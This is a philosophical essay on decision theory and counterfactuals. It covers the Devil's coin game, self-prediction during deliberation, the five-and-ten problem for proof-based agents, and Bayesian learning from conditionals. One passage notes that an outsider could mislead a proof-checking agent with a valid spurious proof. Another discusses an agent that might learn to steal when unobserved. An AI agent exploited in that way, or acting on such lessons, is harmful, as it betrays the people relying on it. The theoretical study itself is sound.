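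Elstein and Williams give hell a value of −100 and leave the number of tosses open. Suppose instead that there are 30 tosses and that hell is worth −10¹². The chance of 30 heads is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If we weight the outcomes by their chances, the value of playing is

(1 − 1/2³⁰) × 1 − (1/2³⁰) × 10¹² ≈ −930

so you should refuse.

Now suppose you follow Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory, which weights each outcome by your credence that it would happen if you played. You are sure that you will not play, and that if you did, the coin would not land heads 30 times in a row. Your credence that you would go to hell if you played is then 0, so the value of playing is +1. According to this theory, you should play, however terrible hell is.

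This result depends on what Elstein and Williams call counterfactual exclusion, the assumption that some outcomes would not happen if you acted, even though they would have had a small chance of happening. A good reason to accept it is that someone who says a fragile glass would have broken if he had dropped it on a stone floor seems to be right. Yet according to quantum mechanics, the glass would have had a minute chance of passing through the floor intact. If the glass would have broken, it would not have passed through the floor. Lewis reached this conclusion by treating such freakish events, which he called quasi-miracles, as making a world less similar to ours, so the closest worlds in which someone drops the glass do not contain them.

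A long enough run of heads is supposed to be freakish in the same way. Thirty heads may not be enough, and Elstein and Williams's own example of exclusion has a billion tosses, but the argument works just as well with a longer run and a correspondingly greater loss.

The problem arises even without complete certainty. If you do play, "if I played, every toss would land heads" is true if and only if every toss lands heads. If you don't play, exclusion makes it false. Your credence in it should therefore be 1/2³⁰ times your credence that you will play. This gives the following values.

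| Credence that you will play | Value of playing, using chances | Value of playing, using counterfactuals with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −930 | −465 |
| 0.01 | −930 | −8.3 |
| 0.001 | −930 | +0.07 |
| 0 | −930 | +1 |

Playing looks better the surer you are that you will refuse. If you start out undecided, you see that the game is dangerous and become confident that you will refuse. But once your credence that you will play falls below about one in 930, the danger no longer outweighs the treat.

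Elstein and Williams show how strange this is by comparing two games. In the first, you go to hell if every toss lands heads. In the second, you go to hell if the tosses produce one particular irregular sequence of heads and tails and some further, almost certain event also happens. The irregular sequence is exactly as likely as all heads, so the second game is slightly safer. But an irregular sequence is not freakish, so exclusion does not apply to it. If an agent is sure she will play neither game and is asked which is better, she will favour the first, even though it carries the higher chance of hell.

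One response is to use counterfactuals about chance. Even if the coin would not land heads every time, there would be a one-in-a-billion chance that it did if you played. This solves the original game, but Elstein and Williams construct another in which the freakish event is part of how you agree to play. For example, you nervously toss many coins while accepting, and go to hell if they all land heads. They argue that the relevant chance is the chance just after you act, when the results of the tosses are already settled. By exclusion, the coins would not all have landed heads, so the chance of hell would have been 0. Imaging has the same problem if the closest worlds where you play exclude the freakish outcome.

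A defender of counterfactual-based decision theory can reject exclusion. She could say that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed, that nobody knows it, and that your credence that every toss would have landed heads should be one in 2³⁰. Playing is then worth −930 whether or not you expect to play. But she also has to say that we are not entitled to be completely certain that the glass would have broken if dropped, only that it is overwhelmingly likely. That seems a small concession, although she must also accept the puzzling facts about untossed coins that Schwarz objected to.

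Rejecting exclusion alone would not be enough. If a counterfactual is true only when its consequent is certain to follow, then "if I played, I would go to hell" and "if I played, I would not" are both false, and neither can supply a sensible weight. The defender needs her credences in counterfactuals to match the chances, so Elstein and Williams conclude that she cannot give "a blank cheque" to whatever theory of counterfactuals turns out to be right. They suspect that people who find her approach natural already base their judgements about counterfactuals on the chances.

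### Can an agent predict her own choice?

These problems begin when an agent becomes sure, or nearly sure, of what she will do before she has finished deciding. Some philosophers think this cannot happen to a rational agent, because someone who is deliberating should have no credences about which option she will choose. Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she fully believes. This is close to Bonanno's assumption. The strong thesis is that she should not assign a probability to choosing any particular option. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both defended something like the strong thesis.

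Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose Maya already prefers keeping quiet to asking, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she keeps quiet and nothing if she asks. She should be willing to pay any price up to £10, because she can buy the bet and then make sure she wins it. If her credence that she will keep quiet is the rate at which she is willing to bet on it, that credence must be 1. Asking is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it was not one of her options. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so an agent's only options would be those she rationally prefers, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that we should not assign such probabilities.

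The weak point is the link between credence and betting. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) finds the arguments of Levi and Spohn unconvincing. In a passage that Levi quotes, Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the bet and keep quiet does not imply being willing to buy the bet on its own. If Maya had any doubt whether she would keep quiet, she would be wary of paying nearly £10 for a bet that could win her at most £10. Levi replies that there is no room for doubt, because buying the bet and keeping quiet is a single option under her control.

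Levi may be right about what Maya should pay, but this does not establish much about her credences. The price she will pay for a bet usually indicates how likely she thinks an event is because she cannot affect the event, but she can affect this one. Her willingness to pay nearly £10 shows that she can make herself win, and someone could have that power while being unsure whether she will use it.

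Spohn has a different argument, which Levi also accepts. An agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each option, and the probability that she will choose an option has no role in the comparison. Levi calls these probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", and he denies that having them is incoherent.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues that we would lose a lot if we couldn't assign probabilities to our own choices while still making them. Suppose you are deciding whether to have red or white wine with dinner. You can surely judge that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Or suppose you are weighing two job offers and one university adds $10,000 to the salary. It is natural to think that you have become more likely to go there,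 although you are still deciding.

Hájek also notes that credences about choices are connected to many other credences. If you believe that your wife will be worried if and only if you go on holiday to Iraq rather than Italy, your credence that she will be worried fixes your credence that you will go to Iraq. So if you may not have a credence about where you will go while you are deliberating, you may not have one about whether she will be worried either. The same applies to credences about what your twin will choose, if you expect him to choose as you do. And if you had a credence about your choice before you began to deliberate, it would have to vanish when you start and reappear when you finish, although you have learned nothing at either point. In another of his examples, you know a great deal about an agent's situation and have formed credences about what she will do, and then you discover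 that the agent is you. It would be odd if this discovery required you to give up those credences.

These examples count heavily against a ban on such credences, but less against the claim that the credences are useless for deciding. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the original idea as the claim that it is not rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do. You could have such evidence, and even a credence based on it, without treating either as a reason for or against an option.

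*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, separates prediction from decision in a similar way. In its example, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you predict that you will go. If you had decided to go, you would also have believed that you would, but that belief would have rested on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence that you were likely to.

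A defender of act probabilities quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) agrees with Levi and Spohn that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am unlikely to do this, so I shouldn't". But he thinks we can prevent this fallacy without banning act probabilities, as long as we don't use an act's probability to calculate that act's expected value.

This is a useful test of the earlier proposals. Maya's 0.58 passes, because it stays the same whether she is certain to keep quiet or still undecided. The values in the last column of the table above fail, because they change with the player's credence that she will play. The mistake in the Devil's game is therefore to let this credence affect what she thinks would happen, which is compatible with Hájek's view that she may have such a credence.

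Bonanno gives an example in which an agent makes a similar mistake by treating his own plans as evidence. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather not die. He thinks carefully about his life, concludes that he is not a psychopath, and plans to press the button. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally sure that he was not one, while only a few of the other subjects were. If 1% of people are psychopaths and 5% of the others are as sure as Paul, the probability that someone so sure is a psychopath is

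0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Paul decides pressing the button is too dangerous and plans not to press it. His friend reads on and reports that every psychopath in the study chose to press a similar button, while some of the non-psychopaths did not. Since Paul plans not to press, he can infer that he is not a psychopath. Pressing would then be safe, so he should plan to press after all.

Paul's confidence that he will not press has become his reason for thinking that pressing would do no harm. Bonanno concludes that a theory of deliberation should not let agents treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence, though he allows Paul to consider how common psychopaths are in general. This circular reasoning shows that a plan is an unstable basis for a decision when changing the plan changes the evidence. It is less clear that Paul should also ignore what his original confidence indicates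 about him, since that evidence would stay the same whatever he chose.

### The five-and-ten problem

People can perhaps avoid relying on predictions of their own choices. This is harder for a program that decides what to do by proving theorems about its own code, because that code determines what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses such a program to illustrate what can go wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

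The agent in their example can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It has its own source code and that of a simple program that represents the world. The world program pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where "if" is the material conditional. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

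The agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems obvious that it will take the $10. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For a given statement, a formal system of mathematics usually cannot prove that if the statement is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem says that whenever the system can prove this, it can also prove the statement itself.

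Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will then find a proof of P. According to P, the $5 pays more than the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true. Discharging the supposition, we can conclude that if P is provable, P is true.
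6. The agent has the source code of both programs, so its formal system can prove everything in steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each step of the proof is valid and P is true. The material conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" holds because the agent does not take the $10. The corresponding counterfactual is false, since the world program would have paid $10 if the agent had taken it. But the agent's method treats the material conditional as if it described what taking the $10 would pay. Further thought does not help, because the proof contains no error for the agent to find.

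Bonanno's Bob could not make this mistake while deliberating, because his list still includes a world in which he turns on the right tap. The agent lacks this protection because it can prove that it will not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem one of spurious counterfactuals. An agent that used conditional probabilities instead of proofs would also have trouble. If it knew that it would not take the $10, probabilities conditional on taking it would be undefined.

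*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The post describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious outsider could make this agent choose badly by giving it a spurious proof, which would pass every check.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the original agent is somewhat biased against the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and takes the $10 only by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof about what each bill pays and then take the better one. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10, because it is easy to prove what this world program pays. But if we replaced the world program with a more complicated one that always pays the same amounts, the shortest proof could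 be a spurious one.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the order of the search matters. Its agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it would take the $5, it could also prove, vacuously, that taking the $10 pays nothing. It would then record $0 for the $10 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it takes the $5. This argument requires the agent to know its own search order, because it must know that it will reach the spurious statement before the sensible one.

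### Repairs and their costs

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do is often not enough to solve the problem. A program can have this uncertainty even if it knows its code perfectly, because its hardware might fail. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem may reason in the same way about that 95%. Even when uncertainty makes the probabilities well defined, they can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left path, and that would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, which would have many other bad effects. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, even if the right path is better.

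In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use a similar example to argue against evidential decision theory, which relies on conditional probabilities of this kind. Conditional on taking the best action, their agent would pay a large sum to have itself reset. Maya's 0.38 has a milder form of the same defect, because she reaches it by asking what would have had to happen for her to act out of character.

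Another fix is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills would sometimes take the $10 and find out what it gets. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

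The agent must accept the results of its random choices, which matters little with two bills but could matter a great deal if one of the options is dangerous. A subtler problem is that trying an action at random shows what happens when the agent takes it unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when the agent is disposed to take it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who would not steal even when it was safe to. An unpredictable theft might turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it and might excuse it as an anomaly. But an agent that learned from this to steal routinely would not get the job.

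The third repair, due to Vladimir Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent considers what its actions would lead to, it looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If its formal system proves only truths, there can be no proof that the agent will not take the $10, because finding the proof would make it take the $10 and so make the proven statement false. The agent therefore cannot use such a proof to show that taking the $10 pays nothing. The only payoff it can prove for taking the $10 is $10.

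This rule keeps every option open until the program has compared them, as Bonanno's assumption does for Bob. Benson-Tilsen shows that, in his model, testing the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect. If the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it would vacuously prove that the action had the highest payoff and would then take it, contradicting its own proof. Benson-Tilsen also proves that no other search order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

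But he does not find this repair fully satisfying. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could immediately take any action it assigned probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. The rule is also dangerous if the formal system contains an error, because an agent that wrongly proved that it would not do something terrible would do it at once, without considering the consequences.

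Soares and Fallenstein show that this protection is limited. They discuss a procedure that looks for a policy that provably leads to the best possible outcome, then moves on to the next best outcome if there is none. The procedure is safe when it evaluates its own options, for the reason just given, but it can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose that program always outputs "Low", and that High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so it is vacuously true that if it outputs "Medium", the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium, although High is better. As in the Devil's game, the certainty that an option will not be taken makes it look too good. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether asking what such a program should have chosen makes any more sense than asking the same of a rock with "Low" written on it.

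Another way to avoid the problem is to separate the agent from the rest of the world. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so the agent could ask what the world program would pay to an arbitrary program that took the $10. The answer is $10, whatever the agent knows about its own code. Causal decision theory does something similar with a diagram of causes and effects. It cuts the links between the action and its usual causes, sets the action to "take the $10", and works out the effects. This is close to how Maya reached 0.58.

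Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the first of these methods gives the right answers in his model. But he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves elsewhere in the world, so he does not adopt it. If an identical program is making the same choice in another room, an agent that treats its own action as a separate variable will hold the other program's action fixed, even though the two actions must be the same. Soares and Fallenstein add that it is not obvious how to pick out the action in a detailed description of the world, where it consists of the behaviour of many transistors. For instance, some actions might require so much computation that the machine overheats, and a diagram that represents the action as a single item could leave this out.

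Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it is simple, not because they expect intelligent machines to get stuck once they have worked out what they are going to do. The agent knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger sum, yet it is hard to say formally what it should believe about the option it won't take. People manage this without difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That is an odd thing to expect, but it does no harm because she is taking the $10 anyway.

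If a program's code determines that it takes the $5, it is logically impossible for it to take the $10, and the usual theories of counterfactuals do not cover this case. The closest-world account does not apply because the same program, run correctly on the same input, gives the same output in every possible world. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic we should suppose to fail if the program took the $10, and what would then follow for other programs. They say that no satisfactory theory answers these questions, and they are not sure that the questions are meaningful.

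## What believing the whole counterfactual says about the actual world

A colleague who has worked with Maya's manager for years tells her that the manager would refuse if she asked for a raise. Maya had already decided not to ask, and the remark doesn't change how sure she is that she won't. But it is evidence about her manager and his budget, neither of which depends on whether she asks.

Maya's credences were 0.2 that he undervalues her, 0.3 that there is a budget freeze, and 0.5 that neither is true. Suppose the colleague judges him so well that, in each case, she is exactly as likely to predict a refusal as he is to refuse. By Bayes' theorem, Maya should then multiply each credence by the probability of the remark in that case, and divide by the sum of these products, 0.58, so that her new credences add up to 1.

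| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of the remark | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He undervalues her | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Budget freeze | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The probability p that something is wrong, meaning that he undervalues her or there is a freeze, rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Suppose a job search is worth 3 to Maya if something is wrong and −7 if nothing is. Its expected value is then 3p − 7(1 − p), or 10p − 7, which is positive when p is above 0.7. The expected value was −2 before the remark and is now about 1.3. Maya therefore starts looking for another job, although she still expects never to ask or to hear him refuse.

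The colleague doesn't have to be this good a judge. If she predicted his answer correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer he would give, the probability that something is wrong would rise to 0.71, which is just enough. At 75%, it would rise only to 0.68, so Maya should stay where she is.

The calculation depends only on how likely the remark was in each case, so the counterfactual does not need a probability of its own, which the triviality results put in doubt. If Maya instead learned that the counterfactual was true on Lewis's truth conditions, she would become certain of a freeze, because only a freeze makes a refusal certain. On Leitgeb's looser conditions, with 0.85 again counting as a very high chance, she would have credence 0.4 that he undervalues her and 0.6 that there is a freeze. Either way, she would be certain that something was wrong, so people who disagree about what the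 counterfactual means can still agree that she should look for another job.

Maya can draw this conclusion because the colleague told her something she did not already know. If she had used her own credence in a freeze to work out that a refusal was likely, she could not then treat the likely refusal as further evidence of a freeze, because she would be counting the same opinion twice.

### Reaching the same numbers by supposing

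Maya could have reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17 without talking to anyone. She supposes counterfactually that she asks, which leaves her credences about the budget and his opinion of her unchanged. She then imagines hearing him refuse and considers why he refused. The products are again 0.18, 0.30 and 0.10, so within the supposition, something is wrong with probability 0.83 and a job search is worthwhile.

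Then she drops the supposition. She has heard no refusal, real or predicted, so her credence that something is wrong is still 0.50. She may still believe that a refusal would be a bad sign, but that gives her no reason to think there is one. Updating her CV because of what she imagined would be a mistake. After her colleague's remark, the same 0.83 is her actual credence, and she can act on it.

To get these numbers, Maya has to suppose that she asks and then treat the refusal as something she finds out. If she instead stipulated both that she asks and that he refuses, holding fixed everything that doesn't depend on either event, her credence in a freeze would stay at 0.3, because she wouldn't be treating the refusal as evidence. If she supposed as actual that she asked, she would start from the credences she would have on learning that she had asked, which are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. Imagining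 a refusal would then raise the probability that something is wrong only to 0.61.

### From a counterfactual to its ground

The ground of a counterfactual consists of the actual facts that make it true. For example, Edgington imagines telling someone that he will get a shock if he touches a certain wire. He doesn't touch it. She then tests the circuit, finds no current, and concludes that the power must be off, so he would not have got a shock. She reasons from the ground to the counterfactual, but one can also reason in the other direction. If a trustworthy electrician tells someone that the wire would not have given him a shock, he can infer that the power is probably off and check whether the food in the freezer is thawing.

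How much one can infer from a counterfactual depends on how many different facts could ground it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Nelson Goodman's example of a match that nobody struck. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true only if the match was dry, oxygen was present, and the wind was light, among many other conditions. Anyone who accepts the counterfactual on good authority has evidence for each of these conditions, but someone who learns that the match would not have lit knows only that at least one was missing. Maya is in a similar position, because either a freeze or a low opinion of her would explain a refusal. She becomes much more confident that something is wrong than about what it is.

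Goodman worried that nobody could say in general which facts to hold fixed when supposing that someone strikes the match. We cannot hold fixed every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. He suggested holding fixed the facts "cotenable" with striking it. But these seem to be the facts that would still be true if someone struck it, which is another counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

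This makes it harder for a listener to infer the ground, because speakers can hold different facts fixed. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, one person says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, and another says that he would have used catapults. Both remarks can be reasonable, because the first speaker is thinking of Caesar's ruthlessness and the second of the weapons he knew. A listener who confuses the two will draw the wrong conclusion about Caesar.

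Sometimes a counterfactual is based only on the speaker's evidence. In a case that Edgington adapts from Paul Grice, the organiser of a treasure hunt tells her that the treasure is in either the attic or the garden. She searches the attic, sends her partner to the garden, and finds the treasure. When her partner asks why she had to search the garden, Edgington answers that if it hadn't been in the attic, it would have been in the garden. This sounds acceptable, but her partner should not infer that the organiser had chosen the garden as a second-best hiding place, because the remark is based only on the organiser's hint.

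Maya should therefore ask what her colleague's remark is based on. If the colleague has seen the department's accounts, the remark is evidence of a freeze. If she is only repeating that nobody in the office ever gets a raise, Maya learns less from the remark about what her manager thinks of her.

### Inferences about whether the antecedent is true

Before Maya heard the counterfactual, she knew that she would not ask. In many everyday inferences, however, a person believes the counterfactual first and uses it to find out whether its antecedent is true. Edgington gives the example of a doctor who rules out a liver problem because the patient's blood test was normal and would not have been normal if there had been one. The visitor who sees a dark house and infers that the family is out reasons in the same way.

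Such arguments are not conclusive, since the family may have gone to bed early or there may be a power cut. The inference also fails if they always leave the lights on when they go out, since the lights would then be on whether or not they were at home. According to Edgington, we have a good argument for a hypothesis if what we observe was likely supposing the hypothesis is true and unlikely supposing it is false, provided the hypothesis was not too improbable to begin with.

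This use of counterfactuals helps explain why people take later events into account when assessing them. The mechanic did so when he told Edgington that she would have died in the plane crash. An acquaintance who has heard about the crash and is surprised to see her can reason that she must have missed her plane, because if she had caught it she would be dead. He could not infer this from the odds at takeoff, when the plane was very likely to land safely.

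A counterfactual can also be evidence that its antecedent is true, as in the example of Jones's doctor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Alan Ross Anderson. The fact that arsenic would have produced Jones's symptoms supports the conclusion that he took it, but only if the symptoms would be unusual otherwise. Suppose the doctor starts with a credence of 0.01 that Jones took arsenic, and thinks that arsenic would certainly produce these symptoms. If only one in a thousand patients who have not taken arsenic have them, her credence should rise to

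0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

If one in five such patients have them, it should rise only to about 0.05.

The corresponding indicative would be useless to her, because "If Jones took arsenic, he is showing exactly the symptoms he is showing" is true whatever he took. When she supposes as actual that he took arsenic, she keeps her evidence about his symptoms, so they must match. If she supposes it as counterfactual instead, she sets his symptoms aside, because they may depend on what he took. She works out from her knowledge of arsenic what it would do to him, then compares the result with what she sees.

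Some theorists, including Brian Leahy and Julia Zakkou, argue that counterfactuals in some sense assume that their antecedents are false. They have to explain how the doctor can use a counterfactual to argue that its antecedent is true without contradicting herself. On the more common view, the grammar of the colleague's remark gives Maya no reason to think that she won't ask, and she is sure she won't because she has decided not to.

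### Learning a conditional from someone else

What Maya should believe after the remark was easy to work out because the example specifies how likely the colleague was to make it in each case, but there is no agreed general rule for learning a conditional. Under the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, someone who learns an ordinary proposition E should replace her credence in each proposition X with her earlier P(X | E). It is unclear how to apply this rule to "if A, C" if the conditional does not express a proposition, or if people disagree about which proposition it expresses.

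Philosophers have discussed this mainly for indicative conditionals, whose antecedents the learner thinks may be true. They have focused on how learning the conditional should affect her credence in the antecedent. Igor Douven used three examples to argue that the answer varies from case to case.

In the ski trip example, Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, which surprises him. He thinks it unlikely that she passed a recent exam. Then another friend tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her on a ski vacation. Harry remembers the outfit and becomes more confident that she passed.

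In the driving test example, Betty thinks her neighbours' son Kevin is about as likely as not to have passed. She notices that his parents have started digging up their garden. Her mother then tells her that if Kevin passed, his parents will throw a garden party. A party in a dug-up garden is unlikely, so Betty becomes less confident that he passed.

In the sundowners example, Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel while they watch the sunset. Sarah thinks it might rain, but that they could still enjoy the view from inside if it did. Marian finds out that a wedding party will use the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks there. This should not change Sarah's credence that it will rain.

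The simplest way to apply conditionalization is to treat "if A, C" as the material conditional, "either not A or C". Learning this rules out the cases in which A is true and C is false. Since A is true in all of them, A loses some of its probability and "not A" loses none. Updating on the material conditional can therefore never make the antecedent more probable, and it usually makes it less probable. The result can be absurd. If Sarah gives rain a credence of 0.3 and is 90% sure that they could have their drinks inside if it rained, learning the material conditional reduces her credence in rain to

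0.03 / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.04

But where a wedding party will sit is no evidence about the weather.

The method works even worse for someone who disbelieves the antecedent. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.01 that she will ask, and that it is the same in all three cases. Learning "either I don't ask or he refuses" would raise her probability that something is wrong from 0.50 to only 0.502. If she were certain that she would not ask, she would already be certain of the material conditional, and learning it would change nothing, even though her colleague's remark was good evidence about the budget.

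Benjamin Eva, Stephan Hartmann and Soroush Rafiee Rad defended the material conditional in some of Douven's cases by adding other things that the learner knows or learns. Harry, for example, learns that Sue bought a ski outfit as well as what his friend tells him. *How to Revise Beliefs from Conditionals* (Hartmann and Hahn, 2021) describes how the two together can raise his credence that she passed. In one illustration, Harry starts with a credence of 0.3 that Sue passed. He gives a ski trip a 40% chance if she passed and 10% if she did not, and gives her buying an outfit an 80% chance if she is going and 20% if she is not. Conditionalizing on the outfit and the material conditional raises his credence that she passed to 0.35.

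But the outfit accounts for all of this increase. With these numbers, seeing the outfit raises his credence to 0.42, and learning the material conditional then lowers it to 0.35. In Douven's story, by contrast, hearing the conditional makes Harry more confident.

The story makes better sense if Harry takes the conditional to be about the fact that grounds it. Suppose he infers that Sue's father has promised her a ski trip if she passes. The promise makes a trip certain if she passed, but does not by itself change the probability that she passed. Her buying an outfit is now much stronger evidence that she passed. The probability that she passed and bought an outfit is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the probability that she failed and bought one is still 0.182. Harry's credence that she passed should then be 0.24 divided by 0.422, or about 0.57, up from 0.42 before he inferred the promise.

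The same approach handles the other two examples. Betty learns of a plan that makes the digging count as evidence against Kevin's success, while Sarah learns of a booking that is unrelated to whether it rains. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad similarly suggest that Sarah tacitly learns that something would rule out having drinks inside if it rained, and that she regards this obstacle as independent of whether it rains.

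Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don’t Learn from Conditionals*, object that this changes the story, because nobody tells Sarah about an obstacle. They also point out that "something would prevent us if it rained" looks very much like the conditional she was supposed to be learning. The complaint is fair if the aim is a mechanical rule, which would have to specify which obstacle to add. It is weaker against the explanation of why Sarah's credence in rain stays the same, because a sensible listener would assume that Marian had found out something about the hotel.

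### A general rule and its counterexamples

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also proposed a general rule for conditionals that make the consequent C more likely, but not certain, given the antecedent A. The learner raises P(C | A) to its new value and otherwise changes her credences as little as possible, according to a standard measure of the distance between sets of probabilities. This alone leaves her credence in A unchanged, so they added a second requirement, which depends on how likely she thought C was beforehand.

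- If P(C) was above 1/2, her credence in A must rise.
- If P(C) was exactly 1/2, her credence in A must stay the same.
- If P(C) was below 1/2, her credence in A must fall.

The idea is that learning that A would lead to C should make A more credible to someone who already expected C, and less credible to someone who thought C unlikely. This is often reasonable. If you are nearly certain that a match will go ahead and learn that rain would probably cancel it, you might take your confidence about the match as a sign that no rain is coming.

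Günther and Trpin show that the rule gives the wrong results for examples that its own authors discuss. Under the rule, Harry would have to become less confident that Sue passed, because he thought it unlikely that her father would take her skiing. The rule also cannot take the outfit into account, because it considers only the antecedent and the consequent. Sarah would similarly have to become less confident that it will rain, because she thought it unlikely that they would have to give up their drinks.

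A separate method, proposed alongside the rule, covers conditionals that make the consequent certain, and it handles both examples. Günther and Trpin reply that this hardly helps. If Harry heard the remark on a noisy street and was only 99% sure that a pass would mean a ski trip, the general rule would apply, and his credence that Sue passed would have to fall instead of rise.

Günther and Trpin add an example in which the consequent is likely. Bob's friend Laura regularly performs a rain dance, and he expects her to do one tomorrow. Someone tells him that if it is sunny tomorrow, she will do one. According to the rule, Bob should become more confident that it will be sunny, because he already expected the dance. They extend the rule to include other relevant propositions, such as Sue's outfit, but it still fails in cases like Bob's. They conclude that the rule suits conditionals whose consequent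 is evidence about the antecedent, and that many conditionals are not like this.

Hartmann, who helped develop this approach, later found a different problem with it. He and Hahn show that if Harry learns the conditional without complete certainty, his credence that Sue passed can rise and then fall as the conditional becomes stronger. They propose that someone who learns "if A, C" should increase her credence in "A and C" instead of increasing P(C | A). This removes the reversal in the ski trip example. But they also prove that, when the learner receives no other information, the new rule always raises her credence in the antecedent. Sarah would therefore become more confident that it will rain just because she heard about the wedding party's plans.

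Another approach starts from the speaker's reasons for using a conditional. Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2022), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, model a speaker who asserts "if A, C" only when she thinks C is sufficiently probable given A, and who prefers the most informative statement she is entitled to make. If she knew A was true, she would normally say so, so a listener who hears the conditional can infer that she is unsure about A. He combines this with what he already believes about how A and C are likely to be causally related. Depending on the context, his credence in A may rise, fall or stay the same, as in Douven's three examples.

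This model covers only indicatives, and some of its inferences would not carry over to counterfactuals. Marian uses an indicative because she does not know whether it will rain, but Maya's colleague may know that Maya won't ask, and choose the counterfactual "he would refuse if you asked" for that reason.

In his earlier doctoral thesis, Günther proposes a method that does cover disbelieved antecedents. One learns a conditional by interpreting it as Stalnaker does and updating on it by imaging. He reports that this gives the right result in all of Douven's examples. It also works when the antecedent has probability zero, whereas rules that adjust P(C | A) need the antecedent to have positive probability.

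Nobody has yet turned the idea of learning the ground into a complete method. Günther and Trpin find an account by the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh promising. On his account, a person who learns a conditional first learns a causal model of how its consequent depends on its antecedent. But Günther and Trpin note that he has no general rule for choosing the model. Maya's example avoids this problem only because it lists in advance the three possible explanations for a refusal.

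### Experiments that compare supposing with learning

Maya reached 0.83 both by taking account of her colleague's remark and by supposing that she asked and heard a refusal. Bayesian theory requires a similar match when someone supposes as actual that an event has happened. That person's credences under the supposition should equal those they would have if they learned only that the event had happened. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern.

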